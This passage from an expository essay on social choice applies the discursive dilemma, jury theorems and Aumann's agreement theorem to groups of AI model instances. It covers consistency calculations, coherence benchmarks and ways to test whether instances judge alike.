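Members who judge the same way but have different evidence get no such protection. Let m be the method that all the copies share, which turns a body of evidence into a consistent and complete judgment set. Suppose that for every such set on the agenda, there is some body of evidence from which m would reach it. Then for any profile (J₁, …, Jₙ), we can give each copy i a body of evidence from which m reaches Jᵢ, and the copies will produce exactly that profile. The group's domain is therefore universal, and the impossibility theorem applies in full. List and Pettit do not make this argument themselves.

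Suppose that a company asks three copies of one model about a late delivery, and that each copy receives part of the correspondence:

| | Documents in the file | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Signed contract; email in which the buyer accepts a later date | yes | no | no |
| Copy 2 | Letter withdrawing the offer before signature; courier's log showing late delivery | no | yes | no |
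| Copy 3 | Signed contract; courier's log showing late delivery | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | | yes | yes | no |

This is the same situation as in the contract court. No copy has reasoned badly, and if two copies swapped files, they would swap verdicts too. The three copies' shared software makes no difference to the vote.

The argument holds only if every judgment set can be reached from some evidence, which is not always true. A model might be so reluctant to find a breach that no file would persuade it, and its copies could then never produce the table. But majority voting fails whenever three files lead to the three views in the table, even if other judgment sets are unreachable.

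Partial overlap between the files can prevent the contradiction. If all three files contained the signed contract and none contained the letter of withdrawal, no copy would doubt the contract, and the profile would be value-restricted. With two premises, agreement on either one removes the problem, but with three, the copies could still split over the other two.

### Copies with the same odds

Copies with the same odds of giving each answer can disagree even when they read the same file. We can calculate the consequences of a given amount of variation, but finding out how much real models vary takes experiments.

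Let p be "valid contract" and q be "breach". Suppose that each copy independently accepts both, only p, or only q, each with probability 1/3. A majority accepts p exactly when fewer than half the copies accept only q, because all the others accept p. Likewise, a majority accepts q exactly when fewer than half accept only p. The group rejects "p and q" exactly when fewer than half accept both. The group therefore contradicts itself exactly when each of the three views is held by fewer than half the copies.

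If n is odd, at most one camp can contain more than half, so the three chances add up:

P(inconsistent) = 1 − 3 × P(X > n/2),

where X is the size of any one camp. It follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/3, so P(X = k) = C(n, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n.

With three copies, the chance that a given camp has two or three members is 7/27, so the chance of a contradiction is 1 − 3 × 7/27 = 6/27, or 22 per cent. A direct count confirms this, since 6 of the 27 equally likely outcomes put each copy in a different camp. The chance rises to 37 per cent for five copies, 63 per cent for 11, 92 per cent for 31 and 99.9 per cent for 101.

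Adding copies can therefore make inconsistency more likely. A single copy is never inconsistent. But a large group closely reflects the underlying odds, so about two thirds of its members accept p, about two thirds accept q and about one third accept both. The group's majority views are then inconsistent, because most members accept p and most accept q, but most reject "p and q".

Copies of a steadier model rarely contradict themselves as a group. If each copy accepts both p and q 90 per cent of the time, only p 5 per cent of the time and only q 5 per cent of the time, three copies produce a contradiction only when one accepts both, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. The probability of this is 6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.35 per cent. With 11 copies, the probability of a contradiction is about 0.03 per cent, because the copies that accept both are almost always a majority.

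For a model with these three possible answers, the risk of inconsistency falls toward zero as the group grows if one complete answer has a probability above one half. Otherwise, the risk approaches certainty.

### How the risk changes with the size of the group

List allows for all four views, including the view that neither condition holds, and calculates the risk exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the divisions that satisfy the three inequalities. A division into a, b, c and d has the multinomial probability

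n! / (a! b! c! d!) × P₁^a P₂^b P₃^c P₄^d,

where P₁ to P₄ are a member's chances of holding each view. With three members, the only division that fails is one member in each of the first three camps, so the formula reduces to 6 P₁P₂P₃. The paper appeared in a journal in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. These are some of its figures, with the odds in the order both, only p, only q, neither:

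| Members | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 35.7% | 34.3% | 29.9% |
| 31 | 24.9% | 51.8% | 44.2% | 28.4% |
| 101 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 15.6% |
| 1,001 | 25.0% | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0.1% |

The odds in the second and third columns are almost the same, but the risks end far apart. On each proposition, a large group gives the answer that a single member is more likely to give. When a member has a 49 per cent chance of accepting both p and q, the likely answers are yes to p, yes to q and no to "both", so the risk climbs towards 100 per cent. At 51 per cent, the likely answer to "both" becomes yes, and the risk eventually falls to zero. With equal odds, the group's votes on p and q behave like two tosses of a fair coin. Both come up yes a quarter of the time, but "both" loses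 because only a quarter of the members accept it.

Even in the favourable columns, contradictions become more common as the group grows before they become rarer. At 55 per cent, a group of 11 contradicts itself more than twice as often as a group of three. Someone who moves from three copies to 11 to get a steadier verdict may therefore get more contradictions.

List also calculates the risk of inconsistency from members' accuracy. Suppose p and q are both true, and each member judges each of them correctly with the same probability, independently of the other. A member who is right 70 per cent of the time on each question is right about both only 49 per cent of the time, so a large group of such members will almost certainly accept p, accept q and deny that both hold. As the group grows, the risk approaches certainty if accuracy is between 50 and about 71 per cent (the square root of one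 half), and vanishes if accuracy is higher. If p or q is false, the risk also vanishes for any accuracy above 50 per cent, because the majority rejects a false premise and the conclusion.

The threshold for k premises is the k-th root of one half, so it rises from 87 per cent for five premises to 93 per cent for ten. Suppose copies of a model check a product against ten safety requirements, all of which it meets, and each copy has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right on each requirement. The chance that a copy passes the product on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A large group voting by majority would therefore contradict itself, finding that the product meets each requirement but does not meet all ten.

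This calculation assumes that a member's errors on different questions are independent. List notes that the inconsistencies disappear if a member who is right about p is always right about q too, since every member is then either right about everything or wrong about everything. Inconsistency is therefore less of a risk with a model whose mistakes cluster, for instance because it misread one page of the file, than with one whose mistakes are scattered.

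Votes on rankings are less prone to inconsistency. In List's model of a choice between three options, the chance of a voting cycle approaches zero as the group grows, provided each member is slightly more likely to put the best option first than to put any other option first. The same slight competence makes the discursive dilemma nearly certain in a large group when both premises are true. List also cites, as anecdotal evidence, a study of a 1990 referendum in California in which fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters supported the winning combination of three environmental measures. No contradiction arose because the voters did not have to judge a further question that depended on all three.

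### Copies whose odds differ

An organisation's copies work from different instructions and documents, so they rarely all have the same odds of holding a given view. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, model members that each have their own probability distribution over the possible views. A hypothetical adversary chooses these distributions from a fixed set to make an inconsistency as likely as possible, and the members then vote independently.

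Liu and Xia prove that, as the group size n grows, the highest probability of inconsistency the adversary can cause falls into one of four classes. It is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed level. The theorem covers any number of premises, any logical link between the premises and the conclusion, and any fixed threshold for each vote. The 1/√n class arises if the conclusion is true exactly when one particular premise is true. The two votes can then differ only if the group breaks a tie in opposite ways, and the probability of a tie shrinks at that rate. The exponential class is the one to aim for. If the menu for the contract problem contains two distributions, under which members accept both premises 64 and 70 per cent of the time respectively, the worst-case probability of inconsistency falls exponentially.

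Whether the risk falls exponentially as the group grows depends on mixtures of the distributions, so it is not enough to test each kind of member separately. Suppose an organisation briefs its copies in three different ways. Copies with the first briefing accept both p and q 90 per cent of the time, copies with the second accept only p 90 per cent of the time, and copies with the third accept only q 90 per cent of the time. Each kind of copy holds each of the other two views 4 per cent of the time and accepts neither p nor q 2 per cent of the time. A group made up of any one kind would almost never contradict itself. But a group of three copies, one with each briefing, contradicts itself whenever each copy holds a different one of the three main views, which happens 73 per cent of the time. In larger groups with equal numbers of each kind, each of these views has an average probability of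 about 33 per cent, and contradiction becomes almost certain as the group grows. Running one copy many times on one prompt would show very steady answers and miss this risk.

The theorem requires every member to have some chance of holding every view. The one-third example does not meet this requirement, because no copy there ever rejects both p and q. The requirement is met, and the risk remains, if each copy rejects both 1 per cent of the time and holds each of the other views 33 per cent of the time. For these odds, List gives the risk as 21.6 per cent for three members, 61.9 per cent for 11 and 99.9 per cent for 101. Liu and Xia's corollary for members with identical odds also implies that the risk does not vanish in this case.

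### Why competence on every question matters

Theorem 4 in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper seems to show the opposite. It extends Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes almost certain to answer a yes-or-no question correctly as the group grows, if its members vote independently and are each right more often than not. The extension covers many linked questions and numerical estimates, which the group combines by taking medians. It assumes that members' judgments are independent and identically distributed once the truth is fixed, and that members are competent on every issue. Competence means that each member has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to being right more often than not. As the group grows, the probability that its answer to each question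 is correct approaches one. Since the true answers are consistent with each other, the probability that the group's answers are inconsistent approaches zero.

The copies in the one-third example are independent and identically distributed, so they must break the assumption of competence. They break it whatever the truth is:

| If the truth is | Chance of being right on p | Chance of being right on q | Chance of being right on "both" |
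|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only p | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only q | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every row must have at least one entry below one half, because if copies were competent on all three questions, the true answers would be yes, yes and no, which contradict each other. Similarly, List's members are 70 per cent accurate on each premise but get the conclusion right only 49 per cent of the time. Anyone relying on Theorem 4 therefore needs to check accuracy on the conclusion as well as on each premise.

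Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic". Unequal ability among members is the lesser problem, since the group still becomes reliable if members are competent on average. Shared influences and misleading evidence are more serious. Members who talk to each other or read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, and some situations make most people more likely to be wrong than right.

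Their Theorem 5 allows for both. It assumes that members are independent only once everything that influences them in common is held fixed. It also assumes only that members tend to be competent, meaning that a competence level above one half is at least as probable as the level equally far below it. Larger groups are then still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy usually levels off below certainty because some situations mislead everyone.

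For copies of one model, the common influences include the model itself. If its training leads it to misread a clause, most of the copies that see the clause will probably misread it, however many there are. If they all misread it in the same way, the group will be consistent and wrong. If the misreading leaves the copies reliable on each premise but not on the conclusion, adding copies will make a contradiction more likely.

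## Test whether instances of one AI model judge alike

The risks in the last section depend on how likely a model is to reach each view, which only experiments can show. Anyone who plans to staff an organisation with instances of one model can run these experiments beforehand, using the kind of linked questions the organisation will face. At every stage the tester should record each instance's complete set of judgments, because separate tallies for each question don't show how often the judgments occur together. If 70 per cent of runs find a contract and 70 per cent find a breach, the share that finds both could be anything from 40 to 70 per cent. A large group would contradict itself if that share were 40 per cent, but not if it were 70.

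### Start with one instance

Judgment aggregation theorems assume that each member's judgments are consistent. If all members hold the same contradictory judgments, the group adopts them by unanimous vote. The first stage therefore asks individual instances logically linked questions and counts the sets of answers that cannot all be true.

Language models used to fail such tests badly. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether it is not. Newer models rarely make such plain mistakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) used 50 items to check whether models ever rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did on 5 per cent of items and Mistral Large on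 10 per cent. The same five models did much worse on questions where a probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity grows, with 28 to 33 per cent of comparisons going the wrong way.

Most recent tests have models give probabilities, which reveal inconsistencies that yes-or-no answers would hide. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, includes a check that fits the contract case. To pass, a model that gives an 80 per cent chance that the contract is valid, and a 50 per cent chance of a breach if it is valid, must give a 40 per cent chance that the contract is valid and was breached.

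Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested all such links at once. They showed 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. They then calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers, which is zero only if the answers are coherent. One model gave 40 per cent to a small fall, about 38 per cent to a small rise, and about 82 per cent to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.2 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

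When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. The tester should therefore copy the arrangement the organisation will use. In some organisations, each member judges every question in one session. In others, different departments judge contract, breach and liability in separate sessions, so the organisation can contradict itself without holding a vote. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a design that covers both cases, in which the tester asks for the same set of probabilities first in independent sessions and then within one chat.

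*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used separate sessions to test seven frontier models on 1,590 prompts each. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model must infer from past reports whether one of them is careful or careless. The model estimates the chance of closure directly, the chance that the source is careful, and the chance of closure if the source is careful and if it is careless. The last three estimates imply a chance of closure, which should equal the direct estimate. Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds, a scale on which a gap of 0.1 equals about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent.

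| Model | Average gap | Gap on linked claims described in words | Gap that persists when the wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

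The items in the middle column ask for the chance that several claims are all true, so they have the same structure as the contract case. Haiku's gap on them is 0.80, equivalent to the distance between 50 and 69 per cent. All seven models were nearly coherent on calculations that state every probability. Reasoning for longer did not help, and the two most coherent models reasoned the least. Within every model, answers with large gaps were further from the truth, so a tester can use the gap to find unreliable answers when nobody knows the right one.

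An inconsistency of two percentage points changes a yes-or-no verdict only if the model's confidence is within about two points of 50 per cent. An inconsistency of 19 points can change many verdicts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews, reviews several studies in which extra training made models' probabilities more coherent, so developers may be able to narrow the gaps further.

### Why coherent confidence is not enough

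A model can pass every one of these tests and still contradict itself when it has to answer yes or no. For example, it might assign equal probability to three possibilities: only p is true, only q is true, or both are. Its confidence is then 2/3 in p, 2/3 in q and 1/3 in "p and q", which is coherent. But if it says yes only to claims that are more likely than not, it says yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q", which is the discursive dilemma within a single model.

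A stricter threshold does not remove the problem. In the lottery paradox, a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99 per cent likely will believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win.

*From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) shows that turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs resembles voting closely enough for theorems to carry over. The paper looks for a rule that works for every coherent assignment of probabilities, always produces consistent and complete beliefs, accepts whatever is certain, and decides each proposition from its probability alone. No such rule exists for agendas whose propositions are linked richly enough.

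This follows from the results on dictatorship. If such a rule existed, a group could treat the share of its members who accept each proposition as that proposition's probability and apply the rule. These probabilities would be coherent because each member is consistent. The group's aggregation rule would then always give consistent results, settle each proposition separately and respect unanimity. On a totally blocked and even-number-negatable agenda, only a dictatorship meets all three conditions. But a rule that uses only the shares gives the same result no matter which members hold which views, so it cannot be a dictatorship.

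In *The Relation between Degrees of Belief and Binary Beliefs* (2021), Dietrich and List trace the problem to the requirement that belief in each proposition depend only on that proposition's probability. Any workable link between probabilities and beliefs has to be "holistic", meaning that it depends on several propositions together. For example, an instance that adopts the most probable complete account of a case will have consistent beliefs about it.

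A majority vote among many independent copies applies the same "more likely than not" rule to the model's own distribution. This helps on a single question, and *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves a counterpart of Condorcet's jury theorem for agents that share the same initial beliefs and choose among several answers. On linked questions, the vote turns probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for "yes" into a near-certain yes, yes and no. The tester can therefore predict a large group's views by keeping every answer that one model gives in more than half its runs, and then check whether those answers can all be true.

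How often a model gives a verdict may differ from the confidence it reports. A model that reports 67 per cent confidence in a breach might answer "breach" in two runs out of three, or in every run because it always gives the more likely answer. In the second case, instances that take the three questions in separate sessions will all answer yes, yes and no. The tester should record both the stated confidence and the verdicts.

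### Repeat the question, then change what should not matter

The third stage begins by giving many instances exactly the same input. Thirty runs are a reasonable minimum, but even if all 30 agree, a different answer could still turn up in nearly 10 per cent of future runs, because at that rate 30 agreeing runs in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Even if 90 per cent of runs say yes, two instances will disagree 18 per cent of the time.

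Testing a model on identical inputs can make it look far steadier than it will be in use. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five passes. They then added a sentence from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of these notes made the probabilities significantly less coherent, and the worst raised incoherence about tenfold. A possibly relevant news headline about the company also reduced coherence. The tester should therefore vary the wording, the order of the documents and the surrounding detail, and count how often the verdict changes.

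Varying a question's wording also shows whether asking it again would help. Potash asked some questions in three forms, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap and varied about equally from one wording to the next. GLM's gaps scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's gaps stayed on the same side of zero for a given question, so asking again would mostly reproduce them.

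When questions are linked, the effect of their order needs a separate test. An instance that first finds a contract and a breach may base its verdict on those findings, whereas one that starts with the verdict may fit the findings to it. If the two orders produce different judgments, members will disagree whenever their forms list the questions in different orders.

Tests on easy cases tend to miss variation. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question on science, general knowledge and coding tasks, and split each model's errors into a part that recurs and a part that varies from run to run. They call the varying share "error-incoherence", which refers to unsteadiness rather than logical contradiction. The share rose as models reasoned for longer. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were steadier than smaller ones on easy questions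 but tended to be less steady on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. The models they tested are now several generations old.

Their measure is also poorly suited to this purpose. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that whenever a model's most common answer is right, the measure attributes all of the model's error to variation. A model that errs once in a hundred runs then scores about the same as one that errs forty times. Counting how often each judgment set occurs avoids this problem.

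Stable verdicts can also be arbitrary. In *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026) had 40 runs from 18 model configurations vote on 50 cases. In 47 cases, a random panel of seven or fewer runs would have matched the full group's verdict at least 99 per cent of the time. Lago and colleagues had written 13 of the cases so that the information given did not settle the answer, yet nine of those still produced a verdict stable enough to pass their test. The runs presumably shared some habit for filling in the missing information.

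### Measure how far errors coincide

Finding out whether instances go wrong together takes cases with known answers. For each pair of instances, the tester calculates the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if one instance's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err on the same cases. If the average correlation is φ, then k voters carry about as much information as

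k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, so its result does not come from copies of one model. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with that correlation could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time.

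Copies of one model probably share more errors than models from different developers, but the amount depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If it has a 20 per cent chance of error on every case, separate runs err independently and φ is 0. If it always fails on the same fifth of cases, φ is 1 and a thousand copies are no more accurate than one. In general, φ is the variance of the error rate across cases divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome. A model that is wrong 80 per cent of the time on a fifth of cases and 5 per cent of the time on the rest also averages 20 per cent. Its φ is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56, so nine copies are equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

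Testers can also look for shared errors by measuring how often instances disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) presents a mathematical model that covers both several AI models and repeated queries to one. It calculates how often a panel of independent advisers will split, with at least two votes on each side. If 20 such advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time on a question, the majority is almost certainly right, but the panel still splits about 61 per cent of the time. A tester who sees far fewer splits than this has reason to suspect shared errors, after allowing for questions that are easier than the average suggests.

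Shared errors make contradictions rarer. Three independent copies with equal odds of accepting both p and q, only p or only q contradict themselves as a group 22 per cent of the time. If the model's training or the text pushes every copy to the same view on 80 per cent of files, contradictions fall to about 4 per cent. On those files, however, the group is right only as often as a single copy, one time in three, and its unanimity makes the answer look better supported than it is. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call this pattern "confabulation consensus". They focus on cases, in small Llama and Qwen models, where most agents repeat the same faulty reasoning and outvote one that has the right answer.

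Some tasks need members to differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between two services, A and B, or waited. A group finished all eight jobs if at least six agents picked A and at least two picked B. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. For two of the models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, the numbers and the overall rate of choosing each service were almost the same in both arrangements. The group results still differed markedly, and groups whose members had different numbers wasted less capacity. Measuring how often single instances choose A would not have shown this difference.

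### Check whom each instance serves

The last stage keeps the case file fixed and changes only the person each instance works for. If the buyer's instance and the seller's instance disagree about whether the goods arrived late, they no longer judge the facts alike. If they agree on the facts and differ only about what to do next, they judge alike but have different goals, and better evidence won't settle the disagreement.

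*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent, all running the same model. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a shared resource. It scored the groups' results rather than their stated judgments, so it does not count discursive dilemmas directly, but some of its settings have the same structure. In one scenario, four researchers' agents sought 288 million tokens of computing from a budget of 100 million, much like the three projects that each fit a budget but together exceed it.

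On the shared budget, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 and 12 per cent, and teams that could not communicate achieved 7 and 2 per cent. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

In another setting, urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic, and booking one meant moving somebody else's routine appointment. These are the success rates when each patient's details arrived over several calls:

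| Model | One agent for all callers | One agent per caller, with messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When callers gave all the details at once, the gap shrank to four points or less for Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, which suggests that scattered evidence caused much of their shortfall. For Opus 5 it stayed at about 12 points. In 80 per cent of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about the patient, but the agents often preferred a later appointment to displacing someone. The copies shared this habit, and one instruction could change it in all of them. With firmer rules on booking and on using information from other callers, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95.3 per cent of all the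 clinic scenarios, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

An agent can also act before seeing a message that another agent has sent it. In group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had it in view when it committed in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns honoured the request, against 46 per cent without the block. A tester should therefore log both what each instance was sent and what it had in view when it gave its verdict.

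### How to read a set of results

Suppose a firm runs these tests on two models, X and Y, and gets the invented results below. It uses one difficult contract file for the first five rows and 200 files with settled answers for the last row.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers, all questions in one session | 0% | 2% |
| Contradictory answers, questions in separate sessions | 4% | 15% |
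| Runs giving the most common judgment set, identical input | 97% | 70% |
| The same, with wording and order varied | 93% | 66% |
| The same, with instances briefed for different users | 44% | 62% |
| Correlation between two instances' errors | 0.8 | 0.3 |

X looks like the safer choice down to the fourth row. Copies of X with the same briefing will almost always agree, and a majority vote among them will be consistent. The fifth row changes this, and the firm needs the full judgment sets to see how. Suppose that, across the different briefings, 44 per cent of instances find both a contract and a breach, 30 per cent only a contract, 22 per cent only a breach and 4 per cent neither. Then 74 per cent find a contract, 66 per cent find a breach and only 44 per cent find liability. Majority votes among three such instances would be inconsistent about 17 per cent of the time, and those among a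 large group almost always would be.

Y varies more than X, but its most common judgment set keeps a majority under every condition, so a large enough group that votes on all the questions will be consistent. The second row rules out dividing the questions between departments staffed by Y. Y's errors are also less alike, so nine copies of Y are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, compared with about 1.2 for nine copies of X. Y is therefore the better choice if the firm wants copies to catch each other's mistakes. A firm that prefers X for its steadiness should give every instance the same briefing and get its second opinion from another source.

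## Pool the evidence before counting verdicts

Instances that judge alike will still disagree if they have read different files. An organisation can give its instances each other's documents, or it can let them compare conclusions until they agree. Comparing conclusions takes less work, and a theorem about people with the same starting beliefs seems to imply that it will succeed, especially for copies of one model.

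### Why copies have a reason to expect agreement

People have common knowledge of a fact if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Economists call the shared starting probabilities a common prior. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that people with a common prior would believe the same thing given the same information, which is nearly the definition of members who judge alike.

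The proof works by contradiction. Suppose it is common knowledge that copy 1 puts the chance of a breach at 70 per cent and copy 2 puts it at 60. In every situation consistent with this common knowledge, copy 1 has seen something that leads it to 70 per cent, or its figure would not be common knowledge. The chance of a breach across all these situations is an average of copy 1's figures in each, so it is 70 per cent. The same argument for copy 2 gives 60 per cent. But the copies share a prior, which gives a breach only one probability across the same situations, so their figures cannot differ.

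If two copies with the same briefing disagree, either chance variation between runs caused it or one of them has seen something the other has not. Two human colleagues might also disagree because of their upbringing or temperament.

Aumann's theorem describes when agreement must hold, and John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how agents can reach it. Two agents take turns stating their probabilities, and each learns from what the other has just stated. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates their 1982 result that such an exchange between ideal reasoners always ends in agreement.

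A textbook example, recast as a delivery dispute, shows how. A parcel arrived on one of nine days, all equally likely, and days 3 and 4 were public holidays. The dispute is over whether it arrived on a holiday. Copy 1 has a depot record that shows only whether the parcel came on days 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Copy 2 has an invoice that shows only whether it came on days 1–4, days 5–8 or day 9. Each knows what kind of record the other has. The parcel actually came on day 1.

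1. Copy 1 knows that the day was 1, 2 or 3, and reports a chance of 1/3.
2. Copy 2 knows that the day was between 1 and 4, and reports 1/2.
3. Copy 1 learns from this that the day was between 1 and 4, which it knew already, and repeats 1/3.
4. Copy 2 can now rule out day 4. If the parcel had come then, copy 1's record would have shown days 4–6, copy 2's report would have narrowed this to day 4, and copy 1 would have reported certainty. Copy 2 moves to 1/3.

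Copy 1 never changed its figure, but repeating that figure gave copy 2 the information it was missing. The two now agree on the figure they would have reached by showing each other their records.

### Where exchanging conclusions fails

Sometimes the exchange ends in agreement but the agents learn nothing. Suppose two copies each see a different fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Each copy puts the chance of a match at 1/2 whether it sees heads or tails, so the other copy learns nothing about its coin from that report. Both will keep reporting 1/2, although either could settle the question by naming the side it saw.

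Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, showed when agents can have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event coincide. There must be a finite set of situations in which it is common knowledge that none of them can tell whether the event occurred, and this must stay true after they all learn that they are in that set. The four ways the two coins can land form such a set.

Ordinary files can have the same structure. For example, one copy might have a letter withdrawing an offer and another the letter accepting it, where the contract is valid only if the acceptance came first. Either date alone may not change the probability that the contract is valid, but the two dates together determine whether it is.

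Complete failure is rare for ideal reasoners. A review on the forum LessWrong of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* replaces the coins with slightly loaded dice, whose six faces come up between 16.4 and 17.0 per cent of the time. Someone who rolls the most likely number then puts the chance of a match at 17.0 per cent, which reveals the roll. But these estimates differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, and even the most coherent model in Potash's tests had average gaps of about two points. Instances that exchanged such estimates would lose the differences in the noise, and yes-or-no verdicts would not show them at all.

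Agreement can also hide how much evidence there is. In another of the review's examples, somebody flips a biased coin twice. The coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and both see heads. Each is 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. If they compare only these figures, they can move to about 94 per cent, but no further, because they may have seen the same flip. If they also say which flip they saw, they can stay at 90 per cent if it was the same one or move to 99 per cent if it wasn't. Likewise, two instances that both report 90 per cent confidence in a breach may have read two independent documents or the same one.

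### Do instances meet the assumptions?

Aumann's theorem needs more than a common prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) examines four assumptions that his proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits. Three of them concern what is common knowledge among the agents: which prior they share, that each updates it by the standard rule of conditional probability, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it.

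Instances of one model probably come closer to a common prior than any two people, because they share the same parameters and so give the same odds of each answer to the same input. They do much worse on the other conditions. Andrews and Sarkar found that a stray remark about coffee could shift a model's probabilities, so the same evidence does not reliably produce the same belief. Models whose probabilities are incoherent are not updating by the standard rule. Instances often do not know that they are talking to copies of themselves. An instance with a different briefing also effectively has a different prior, unless the others know the briefing and allow for it.

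A listener has to work out what the speaker must have seen to hold that belief, which is difficult and different from negotiating a compromise figure. In principle, copies have an advantage over people here, because an instance can ask which documents would have led it to report the same figure. In experiments, however, instances usually simply side with the majority.

Members must also report honestly, and they may not do so if they vote without talking first, even when they share a goal. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) describes a jury of twelve that convicts only by unanimous vote. Each juror has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and each wants to convict only if guilt is more than 99 per cent likely. A juror whose clue points to innocence can reason that their vote matters only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven are following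 their clues, guilt is about 99.98 per cent likely even though the twelfth clue points to innocence, so the juror should vote guilty too. A jury that reasons this way can convict an innocent person. If the jurors show each other their clues first, they all reach the same view, and none of them gains by lying.

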